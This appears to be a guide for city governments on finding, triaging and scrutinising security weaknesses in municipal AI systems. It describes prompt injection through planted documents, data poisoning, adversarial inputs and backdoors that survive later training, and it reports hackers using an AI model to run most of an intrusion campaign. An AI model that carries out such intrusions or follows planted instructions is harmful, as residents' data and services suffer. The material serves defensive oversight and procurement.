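# Security vulnerabilities in public-sector AI systems and how city governments can scrutinise them

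## What makes a city's AI system vulnerable

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank benefit claims for checking, answer residents' questions, help staff draft and summarise documents, and read images from street cameras. Like any computer system, these can have vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone make a system leak information, misbehave or stop. A weakness counts as a vulnerability even if nobody has exploited it. Some are familiar from older software, such as a password shared by many staff. Others come from machine learning, the method by which most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, and officials who have only bought ordinary software may not know to look for them.

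A hypothetical city of about 300,000 people runs three AI systems. The benefits office uses a model that gives each claim a numerical risk score, so that staff can decide which to check first. A consultancy built the model from the city's past claims, and it runs on the city's servers. The public website has a chatbot, which a small contractor built on a large language model (a model that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text) rented from a big AI developer. Before it answers, the chatbot searches a retrieval store, a collection of documents that here holds the city's web pages, forms and council papers. The police department rents a network of licence-plate readers, which are cameras that photograph vehicles, read the plates with image recognition and store searchable records of which car passed where and when. The vendor owns the cameras and keeps the records on its own servers.

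### The parts of a system

Each of the three systems consists of training data, a model, an application, accounts, devices and a vendor, but the city controls different parts of each. For the risk score, the city holds the old claims with investigators' findings attached, the model trained on them, the screen where caseworkers see the ranked list, the logins and the servers. Only the consultancy is outside the city's control. The city has never seen the chatbot's training data and cannot inspect its model. It controls the retrieval store and the accounts of the staff who edit it, and depends on a vendor that relies on a second vendor. The plate readers, unlike the other two systems, include roadside equipment that anyone can walk up to.

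| Part | Typical weakness | Example | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records that are wrong or lopsided, or that someone has corrupted on purpose (data poisoning) | Investigators used to check one district far more than others, and the risk score repeats the pattern | Honest claimants wait; fraud elsewhere passes |
| Model | Misreads an input that someone has altered on purpose (an adversarial input), or reveals records it learned from | A driver alters a plate so that the reader records a different number | Police stop the wrong driver |
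| Application | Treats text it should only read as an instruction (prompt injection) | A document in the retrieval store carries a planted instruction | The chatbot gives residents false advice about a deadline |
| Accounts | Too much access, or access that outlives the job | A former officer's login still opens the plate records | A stranger can trace a resident's movements |
| Devices | Old software, or a connection open to the internet | Outsiders can view a roadside camera's images | Images leak, or the camera stops working |
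| Vendor | A breach or an unannounced change reaches every customer | The developer replaces the language model overnight | Tests that the city ran last month no longer apply |

Security specialists classify such harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. The plate records are no longer confidential if a stranger can look up where someone's car was last Tuesday. Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and nobody changes them without authority. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

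The standard catalogue of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses nearly the same division. Written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it first classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, the field's usual word for confidentiality. For systems that generate text or images, it adds a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. It then classifies attacks by when they happen (during training or during use), what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows about the model.

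The March 2025 edition is the latest final version. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, which are systems that take actions, such as sending an email or running a program, as well as producing text. Officials searching for it will need the term "SI", for super intelligence, which the draft uses where the 2025 edition used "AI". A city whose chatbot only answers questions can work from the 2025 edition, but the draft is more relevant if the chatbot also books appointments or changes records.

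### Security failures and ordinary errors

Suppose the risk score ranks large families too high because past investigators checked them more often. This unintended error harms those families, but Vassilev and colleagues leave such inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. A security failure involves a person who deliberately causes it or takes advantage of it.

The distinction is useful for deciding who deals with a problem, but it is not firm, because an error becomes a vulnerability once someone can predict it and gain by it. A ranking is relative, so if claims from large families sit too high, others sit too low, for example those from single tenants. A dishonest landlord who files many claims may notice, over a year or so, that the office almost never queries claims for single tenants, and begin to invent such tenants. He can do this without breaking into anything or tampering with the model.

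Language models that help programmers sometimes recommend a software package that does not exist, and they make this mistake whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it. *GenAI for Local Governments*, a white paper from MetroLab Network, a Washington nonprofit that connects local governments with researchers, lists the mistake as a cybersecurity risk because a criminal can supply malicious code that looks like the recommended package, and a trusting programmer may install it.

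An error makes a system vulnerable if an outsider can cause it or predict when it will happen. A car thief can exploit a plate reader that always misreads plates in a certain style of frame, but not one that misreads the odd plate at random. Average accuracy does not show this difference, because a model that is right 98 times in 100 may make the same kind of predictable error in the other two. Whoever tests a system for accuracy should therefore give the list of known errors to the security staff, who can check whether an outsider could exploit each one.

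### How AI differs from ordinary software

In ordinary benefits software, a programmer writes the rules into the code, so an auditor can find the line that rejects claims above an income limit and check it against the regulation. The risk score has no such line, because training adjusted a large set of numbers until the outputs matched past findings, and whatever rule resulted is spread across those numbers. A small model with a dozen factors is still fairly easy to inspect, but an auditor who reads a language model's code learns how it computes an answer and very little about which answers it will give.

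A vendor also cannot prove that the model is secure. Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes keep a secret under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proof exists for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Most defences remain in use because they appear to work. In June, NIST (2026) announced its own mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for an approach to security based on continuous monitoring and updating.

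Evidence about a model's security therefore comes mostly from trying to make it fail. Structured testing of this kind, by people or programs, is called red-teaming. It usually produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved their goal. A low rate means the model resisted most of the attacks the testers tried, but it may still be vulnerable to others.

Language models are also vulnerable because they take in the contractor's standing instructions, the resident's question and the documents from the retrieval store as one stream of text. A well-built web form, by contrast, keeps the database command and the applicant's surname apart, so nothing typed in the surname box can run as a command. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of this separation, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old database flaw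 in which typed text does run as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that the comparison helps. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one, and suggests that designers think of the model as a deputy whom outsiders can always confuse. On that view, a city should worry less about whether someone can mislead its chatbot than about what the chatbot could access or do once misled.

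Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it and release the fix in the next update. With a model, the city can sometimes block a bad output in the surrounding application, but this doesn't change what the model has learned. If the model was trained on corrupted records, or on records the city had no right to use, the sure remedy is to retrain it without them, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state. Vassilev and colleagues describe faster, approximate methods that give weaker assurance. MetroLab Network, however, calls deleting a person's data from large models technically infeasible.

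Both descriptions fit the example city. It could probably retrain its risk score over a weekend, since the model is small and the claims are its own. It cannot retrain the rented language model and must wait for the developer. Adding some training of its own would not necessarily remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later training by the customer.

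AI is still software, and much of what goes wrong with it also goes wrong with other software. The IT general controls that auditors expect around any computer system (access rights, change management, logging, back-ups) matter as much for AI as for payroll. So do penetration tests, in which specialists are authorised to try to break in and report how they did it. *AI in Local Government* (Heaton, 2026), an article for the National League of Cities, cites an IBM finding that 97 percent of AI-related security incidents involved systems without proper limits on the data and systems they could reach. The figure covers only incidents, so it doesn't show how many poorly protected systems never came to harm. Still, it suggests starting with access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may see, use or change a system, and with least privilege, which means giving each person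 or program only the access its task needs.

### Who might exploit it

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and what harm would follow. The example city's threat model would have to cover at least five groups of potential attackers, who differ more in what they can reach than in how clever they are.

Criminals attack city systems for money, which they get by selling records or by locking a system until the city pays. AI has lowered their costs. Heaton describes a campaign, disrupted by the AI company Anthropic, in which hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Heaton argues that cheaper attacks make small and mid-sized city offices worth targeting. Insiders don't need AI to get in, because they already have accounts. A login page won't stop an officer from looking up an ex-partner's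 car in the plate records, because he is an authorised user and the system is designed to run such searches.

Claimants control only the content of their own claims, and most are honest. Some will learn, perhaps from an online forum, which wording tends to avoid delays, and will use it to describe their true circumstances. This is hardly an attack, though a fraudster could use the same knowledge. Keeping the model secret gives the city only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues regard attacks by people with little or no knowledge of the system as the most practical kind, because these attacks need only the access that ordinary users have.

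Unlike claimants, the vendor's staff can access the model itself, its training data, and often the records of many cities at once. Even if none of them is malicious, a thief who obtains a support engineer's password gains the same access. Hostile states might also want this access, either to track officials or police officers through number-plate records or to stop city services during a crisis. A vendor that holds the records of several hundred cities is a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than a single city of 300,000 people.

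### What makes cities exposed

Cities hold Social Security numbers, tax files and voting records, often on outdated and poorly protected systems, according to MetroLab Network. Residents usually cannot switch to another provider. An attack also stops services that people need. In early 2025 the ransomware group Qilin, which disables an organisation's computers and demands payment, shut Cleveland Municipal Court for a week. Heaton reports that normal operations took more than three weeks to return and that the court had to reschedule dozens of trials. Although the attack did not target an AI system, it shows how much damage an ordinary intrusion does to a city body, and the example city's three systems would sit on the same kind of network.

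*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, July 2026) is the fullest attempt to explain why governments in particular struggle with AI security. It sets out ten causes of failure in seven institutional domains. Because the paper is about governance, it defines "failure" as an organisation's inability to prevent, detect, attribute or repair a security risk that AI introduces.

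Two of the ten causes concern procurement. Under standard procurement, officials assess price and the vendor's stability and performance under contract, but not where the training data came from or how well the model withstands deliberate manipulation. Vendors also usually run the AI as a service on their own platforms, so a breach of one platform affects all its government clients. Another two causes concern the security team, which was sized for the threats of an earlier period and whose detection tools raise so many false alarms that it misses real ones. Four more arise among staff and in the systems they use: unapproved AI tools, data that ends up on foreign servers, poor training, and outputs that nobody can explain or contest. The last two are structural. No department's mandate covers everyday use of AI, so no one is accountable after an incident. And an employee can adopt a tool in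 minutes, while a rule about it takes months or years. Salahuddin and colleagues call this gap speed asymmetry and believe it makes all the other causes worse.

The typology is conceptual. As the paper acknowledges, it is based on existing literature and the researchers' own judgement, without new interviews or case studies. A city can use it as a list of places to look, but it doesn't show how often each cause leads to a breach or which does the most damage.

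The paper's comparison of the ten causes with five well-known governance frameworks also needs careful reading. According to the text, none of the five addresses the missing mandate, but the accompanying table shows all five partly covering it. The text also praises the "Explain" function of NIST's AI risk framework shortly after listing the framework's four functions, none of which is called "Explain".

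Salahuddin and colleagues found no provision for unapproved tools in any of the five frameworks, and on this point their text and table agree. Use of such tools seems to be common. Heaton cites a 2025 report by the company Menlo Security in which 68 percent of employees used free AI tools through personal accounts and 57 percent entered sensitive data. These figures cover employees in general and come from a firm that sells protection. The rate in a city hall could be quite different. But even one caseworker in the example city who pastes a claimant's medical letter into a free chatbot for a summary sends it outside the city's servers, and nobody in the IT department knows that the tool is in use.

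## Listing the systems and deciding how closely to examine each

An inventory is a list of every AI system the city uses, with the facts an examiner needs about each. The example city has to search in several ways to find them all. The caseworker's free chatbot would not appear in any of its contracts or budgets, and the licence-plate readers would appear in both, but perhaps only as "camera services".

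### Finding the systems

The natural way to start is to ask each department which AI systems it uses. Writing for ICMA, an association of local-government managers, data ethicist Renée Cummings urges cities to make an inventory and suggests looking in budgeting, hiring, emergency response, permitting and service delivery.

The question "Do you use AI?" will miss many systems. Odelberg writes in *Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Local Government* (2024) that the line between a traditional algorithm and an AI one is blurry, and that software companies increasingly use "AI" as a marketing term, so buyers can't easily tell how much of it a product contains. A better form asks whether the software ranks people or buildings, predicts anything, recognises images or voices, or drafts, translates or summarises text. Odelberg's examples of municipal AI include live translation of council meetings,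 flood sensors and models that predict which water pipes contain lead. The engineer who runs the pipe model may think of it as an engineering tool and answer no to a question about AI.

The finance office can search contracts, invoices and purchase-card statements for the names of AI companies and for words such as "analytics" and "automated". Card statements matter because a team can subscribe to a cheap transcription tool without a tender. Free pilots and donated equipment leave no invoice, so someone should also look through trial agreements and grant conditions.

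Vendors sometimes add AI to programs a city already has, so it arrives without a purchase. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exempt a tool that only writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills, but class it as high-risk if it also rates applicants' CVs against the description and recommends candidates. An update could add that function to software the city bought years ago. Administrators should therefore review the feature settings of the main office, personnel and records programs after every major release.

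Tools that staff use without approval are the hardest to find. Network logs show which AI services city computers connect to, and sign-in records show which outside applications staff have linked to their city accounts. Neither shows what happens on a caseworker's own phone. An anonymous survey can fill part of that gap if the city promises not to punish honest answers. The survey should include a question about what task each tool helps with, so that the city can offer an approved tool for the same task and give staff a reason to stop using the unapproved one.

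The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many systems both have missed. Suppose the department survey finds 20 systems, the payment search finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The survey found 10 of the 15 systems in the payment records, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all the city's systems, the city has about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The two searches together found 25, so they missed about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every system is equally easy to find. A free tool that nobody reports using will not appear in either search, so the true number is probably higher.

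### What each entry records

The example city's first three entries might look like this.

| Field | Benefit risk score | Website chatbot | Licence-plate readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of benefits | Web manager | Head of police records |
| Vendor | Consultancy | Contractor, which rents the model from an AI developer | Camera company |
| Model version | Third version, trained on claims up to 2024 | Unknown since the developer's last update | Unknown |
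| Data | Incomes, households, some medical details | Web pages, forms, council papers, residents' questions | Plates, places and times |
| What it can change | The order in which staff check claims | Nothing; it only answers | Sends alerts on which officers may stop a car |
| Who has access | 40 caseworkers, two consultancy engineers | Anyone can ask; six staff edit the documents | 200 officers, the vendor's support staff |
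| Last security test | Never | March, on the previous model | Vendor mentions one; the city has not seen it |

Each system's owner should be a named official rather than a department, so that there is a specific person to call about an incident. Whoever fills in the form should write "unknown" rather than leave a box blank, so that the city knows what to ask the vendor. The date of the last test is of little use without the model version beside it, as the chatbot's entry shows.

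An entry should also record which other systems a tool feeds or draws on. *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the Commission's draft classifies interconnected AI systems as one system, so a vendor cannot avoid a stricter class by splitting its product into modules. The same approach makes sense for security, because an intruder who gets into one part may be able to reach the rest.

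The city has to keep the list current, or the speed asymmetry that Salahuddin and colleagues describe will soon make it outdated. A quarterly check is a reasonable minimum. The owner should also update the entry whenever the vendor changes the model, the city connects new data, or the contract comes up for renewal.

### What a national survey found

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch central-government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35 percent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand.

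Only 5 percent of the systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register. That figure somewhat understates the register's coverage of systems in use, because 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had already ended another 141. Even if every registered system was among the remaining 125 or so, the register covered fewer than one in five of them. An auditor who had used it as the inventory would have missed most of the systems in use.

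The organisations classified most of their systems as minimal risk, and the court concluded that they had an incentive to do so. High-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under EU law, so a low classification saves the organisations work. Many of the classifications may still have been right, since about two thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes. The survey is two years old and covers ministries and national agencies, whose AI may differ a good deal from a city's. But a city benefits office that rates its own software has the same incentive to rate it low.

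### Public registers and private inventories

Some cities publish a list of their AI systems for residents. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened AI registers in 2020, with plain-language entries on what each system is for, what data it uses and how people oversee it. San José, California, publishes a register of algorithms the city has reviewed. Residents and journalists can use these registers to ask questions about a system. A public register is a poor substitute for an internal inventory, which needs details that would be unwise to publish.

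If the example city published its whole table, a criminal could look up known flaws in the listed model or product version and see which system holds medical details and has never been tested. If the entry also gave the exact score above which staff query a claim, a fraudster would know to keep claims below it. Yet a city gains little by hiding the system altogether, because council papers and tender notices often name the vendor already, and many attacks need no inside knowledge of the model.

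A city can sensibly decide field by field what to publish about each system. The public entry can give the purpose, the vendor, the kinds of data, the role of staff in decisions, the date of the last review and a contact for complaints. Version numbers, account lists, network details, exact thresholds and unrepaired weaknesses stay in the internal inventory.

The EU divides its database of high-risk systems differently. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, public authorities must register their use of most such systems before it begins. A recital reproduced in SpringLex (2024) describes the public part of the database as free, searchable and machine-readable, which will help researchers but also attackers who want a list of every authority using a particular product. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and certain national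 authorities. This protects police systems from attackers, but residents cannot learn from the database that a system exists. A city could tell them by publishing a short entry of its own.

### A triage score

The city can't run every test on every system, so it needs a rule for deciding which systems to examine most closely. One workable method is to score each system from 0 to 3 on four questions.

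| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How badly could a failure hurt someone? | Not at all | Inconvenience | Loss of money or a service that the city can restore | Loss of liberty, home or basic income, or injury |
| How sensitive are the data? | Public | Internal | Personal | Health, finances or movements |
| How exposed is it to outsiders? | Staff only, on city servers | Staff only, on a vendor's servers | Outsiders supply some inputs | Anyone can use it or touch its equipment |
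| What can it do? | Drafts text that staff rewrite | Gives information | Steers how staff treat people | Acts without anyone's approval |

A system with a total score of 0 to 4 gets a light examination, in which the city checks accounts and settings and scores the system again after a year. A system that scores 5 to 8 gets a standard examination, in which the vendor answers written questions and city staff test for the weaknesses typical of that kind of system. A system that scores 9 to 12 gets a full examination, which adds a penetration test and red-teaming by people who work for neither the vendor nor the department that owns the system, before launch and after every major change.

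The benefit risk score gets 3 for harm, because a long check can leave a family without rent money, and 3 for data. It gets 2 for exposure, because claimants write the claims but cannot query the model, and 2 for power, because caseworkers make the decisions but the ranking determines whom they check. Its total of 10 means a full examination. The plate readers also need a full examination, with a total of 11. They get 3 for harm, because they can cause a mistaken police stop, 3 for data, 3 for exposure, because anyone can reach the roadside equipment, and 2 for power, because their alerts send officers after a car. The chatbot gets 2 for harm, because a resident could miss a deadline, 1 for data, 3 for exposure and 1 for power. Its total of 7 means a standard examination. If the contractor let it book appointments and change residents' records, its data score would rise to 2 and its power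 score to 3, and the new total of 10 would require a full examination.

Two extra rules keep risky systems from being examined too lightly. Any system with a 3 for harm gets at least a standard examination, whatever its total. Without this rule, a flood-forecasting model could total 4 and pass with a light check because it only gives staff information, runs on a city server and uses public data, even though a wrong forecast could lead to deaths. An unanswered question scores 3, so that a department cannot lower a system's total by not knowing the answer.

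The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and adding the scores assumes that one step in data sensitivity matters as much as one step in harm, which nobody has shown. The method is useful mainly because it makes decisions consistent and open to challenge. Someone outside the department that owns the system should do the scoring, because of the incentive the Dutch auditors found, and an auditor should rescore a random sample of the systems that scored low.

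### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable (which the law bans), high, limited, and minimal or none. A system's level depends on its purpose and its possible effects on people's safety or rights, not on how easily an outsider could attack it. Its legal risk level can therefore differ from its triage score.

The benefit risk score is probably high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists, among the high-risk uses, systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The score probably qualifies even if, as the consultancy might object, the model only orders a queue and a caseworker decides. In its draft guidelines on recruitment, the European Commission classes a system that gives job applicants a background-check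 score as high-risk, although a person formally reviews each case, because in practice the score heavily influences who advances. Applying that reasoning to benefits is an analogy, and the Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and a model that scores claimants on their circumstances almost certainly does.

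The plate readers are harder to classify. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* explains that biometric data come from a living person's physical, physiological or behavioural attributes, and a number plate is none of these. A reader that only compares plates with a list of stolen cars may therefore fall outside the high-risk classes, despite having the highest triage score of the three. But the Act also lists as high-risk some police systems that profile people during investigations, and software that flags drivers by their travel patterns resembles these. The city's lawyers would have to assess each function separately.

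Article 15 sets the security duties for high-risk systems. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protections must cover data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to faults, and deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The risk score would have such a loop if it kept learning from the claims it had picked for checking.

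Article 15 sets no pass mark, so the city has to judge the evidence. The research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page lists documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. The city also needs to ask whether those tests covered deliberate attacks, because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. For example, a report on how a camera performs in rain may not cover number plates that someone has altered on purpose.

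These duties fall mainly on the provider, which may be the city itself. Under the Act, providers include public authorities that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name, and the example city commissioned its risk score from a consultancy. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, the city would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, because it is a public authority.

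None of the high-risk duties described here applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the start for listed uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Older systems are normally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 49 on registration formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. A provider that claims the exemption for narrow tasks must still document its reasoning and register the system, though with less information than before.

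The chatbot has no comparable security duties under the Act if it only answers general questions. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have required that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers of text-generating systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to mark the output as artificial.

### What standards add

A vendor that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU recognises for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published one such standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so a vendor's claim to be "certified under Article 15" deserves suspicion. Under the July regulation, a product that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act,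 the EU's security law for digital products, is also deemed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The city should ask which of those requirements the vendor's declaration covers.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends an inventory of AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. It does not sort systems into classes or prescribe tests for each. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise the framework, so a contract that cites it should name the edition. The attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues is more useful for deciding what a full examination should cover.

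ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its baseline for AI security as a specification in April 2025 and then as a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, and one requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them. The standard applies to AI systems whatever their legal class, so the example city could use it for the chatbot now. However, following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

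## Questioning the vendor and writing the contract

Once the city knows which systems to examine closely, it needs facts that often only the vendor has. The best time to ask for them is before signing, when a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to answer questions, hand over test reports and accept unwelcome terms. After signing, staff learn the product, other software comes to depend on it, and leaving gets more expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, some government AI contracts last a decade or more, so a city that forgets to ask for a right in the contract may go without it for years.

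Cities are often in a weak position before they sign a contract. For *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Many felt they had little leverage, because a vendor that dislikes one city's terms can easily sell the same product to another. Some vendors refused to say how accurate a system was for different groups of residents, or whether they would train their models on what employees typed. They called the information proprietary, changed the subject or stopped answering emails. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample leans towards large cities already interested in AI. Smaller cities may well have even less success with vendors.

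### Purchases that escape the questions

In a conventional purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals, vendors compete, and lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often acquire AI without this process. Free trials, donated tools and purchases below a certain price all bypass it. Employees can pay for small purchases with a city card, and one chief data officer described subscribing to "a mountain of stuff on our credit cards".

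Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated, usually adopting them unchanged. This saves months and often gets a better price, but the city takes on whatever security terms the other government accepted. One city's privacy manager pointed out that the city had thousands of applications under contracts that did not require vendors to announce AI features added in updates. Another city hired a firm to grade its streets to help decide where to spend construction money, then discovered that the firm was using its own AI model to assign the grades.

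Price thresholds are a poor guide to security risk, although they make sense for limiting waste. In the example city, a caseworker pastes medical letters into a free chatbot. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments, therefore recommends reviewing every AI acquisition, whatever its cost. One city in the guide's research added a box to its purchasing software that sends any request involving AI to trained reviewers. Another makes staff submit a request before using any AI tool for work, but keeps a list of approved tools that need no further review.

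Only three of the seven cities had changed how they buy AI. The other four assessed it much like other software. That kind of assessment covers data breaches and compatibility but can miss problems specific to AI. One participant's team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

### What vendors disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments formed in 2023, created a standard form called the AI FactSheet to make it easier to question vendors. It has 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and who oversees it. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, and in practice a vendor has to complete one to join.

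In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (April 2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined whether the sheets give buyers the information they need. They analysed 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the vendors' answers on the sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and settled disagreements by discussion.

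Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten the middle and seven the top. One vendor disclosed only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Even vendors that named a type of data, such as old permit files from city departments, rarely said which cities the files came from. Many vendors left the governance field blank, gave a broken link or said the work was in progress.

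The answers on performance were worse. More than half the sheets got the lowest score (the paper gives both 21 and 22 as the number), and none got the highest. Of the 21 sheets that reported no results, 18 mentioned a performance measure but gave no figure for it. Vendors that gave figures said little about how they had tested their products, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test.

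An accuracy figure like 90 percent is hard to interpret without the number of test questions. A chatbot that gets 18 of 20 questions right scores 90 percent, but its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 percent. If it gets 1,800 of 2,000 right, the range narrows to about 89 to 91 percent. The buyer also needs to know who wrote the questions and who marked the answers.

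The interviews suggest several reasons for the gaps. Because the sheets are public, vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also fear that competitors will obtain detailed answers through public records requests. Some don't know the answers, because they built their product on another company's model and have never seen its training data. The contractor behind the example city's chatbot is in this position. The city can ask the contractor to get the answers from the developer or to state in writing that the developer refused.

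Kuehnert and colleagues still argue that a sheet is useful for starting a dialogue, and that a vague answer shows a city what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, so a city could ask who does the review and what they check. An agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to trap it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and expect cities to also need independent audits, pilots or tests.

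This is a reasonable defence for a city whose staff have time for the follow-up conversation, but a small city may file the sheet and go no further. The study also covers vendors that had joined a voluntary disclosure scheme, and the researchers adapted a rubric that was not designed for this form, so the scores are better evidence of an overall pattern than of how each product performs. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. That would produce more sheets but not necessarily more candid answers, since vendors already had to complete a sheet to join the coalition.

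The researchers scored four topics, and security was not one of them. A public form would also be a bad place to describe unrepaired weaknesses, so the city should ask its security questions separately and in confidence.

### Asking for facts

Vendors find it harder to give a vague answer when a question asks for a date, a number, a name or a document than when it is open-ended.

| System | Open question | Question that needs a fact |
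|---|---|---|
| Benefit risk score | How do you protect the training data? | Who could change the claims between export and training, and where is the record of changes? |
| Website chatbot | Is it safe from manipulation? | Which model version did you test with planted instructions, how many attempts did you make, and how many succeeded? |
| Licence-plate readers | Is the platform secure? | Who last tested the cameras, the apps and the cloud service, on what dates, and when can we read the full report? |
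| Any system | Do you keep our data private? | Which companies receive our data, for what purpose, and how long does each keep it? |

If the vendor refuses, the city should record the answer as unknown, which can raise the system's triage score. A vendor worried about competitors might let city staff read a report on screen without taking a copy. The city's lawyer should check the public records law before the city promises secrecy, because a confidentiality agreement usually can't override that law.

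The city should also attach the answers to the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach. A vendor manager told Johnson and colleagues that holding a vendor accountable depends on having its obligations documented somewhere.

### Ranking the evidence

Vendors offer many kinds of proof that a product is secure. The table ranks them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
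|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | What the vendor wants buyers to believe | Whether anyone has checked |
| Completed questionnaire | What the vendor will state in writing | Whether the statements are true |
| Certificate | An outside body examined certain controls at the company | Whether this product resists attack |
| Test summary | Roughly what testers examined and found | Which findings affect the city, and what the vendor left out |
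| Full test report | The method, the limits of the test and every finding | How the product behaves with the city's own settings |
| The city's own test | How this version behaves with the city's data and settings | Attacks the city did not try, and later versions |

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls, or on ISO certification as a sign of sound practice. These documents may show that a company removes former employees' accounts promptly, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a chatbot follows planted instructions. The researchers found no comparable certificates for how a model behaves. The city should also check that the certificate covers the product it is buying.

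The copyright questions in the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* have one box for a vendor that certifies compliance and another for a vendor that provides documentation. This usefully separates promises from proof, and a city could do the same with every security question on its form.

A city can test a product itself without spending much. One employee in the study by Johnson and colleagues wanted to know how well a translation system handled different languages, but the vendor gave no meaningful figures. After finding that the city already had direct access to the model, the employee measured its accuracy. Another city tries new products on contracts lasting weeks or months. During one trial, a chatbot began inventing answers and behaving unexpectedly with users, and the city learned this before committing to a longer contract.

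The order is not strict, however. Specialists who can read the vendor's source code may find serious flaws that an afternoon of testing at city hall would miss. For a system that needs a full examination, the city should get both the specialists' report and its own test results.

### Reading a penetration-test summary

Flock Safety, a US company that supplies licence plate readers to police departments, published a summary of a penetration test in September 2026. The security firm Bishop Fox carried out the test between 12 January and 27 March. Flock's chief information security officer wrote the summary, *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), so it is the vendor's account of the testers' work.

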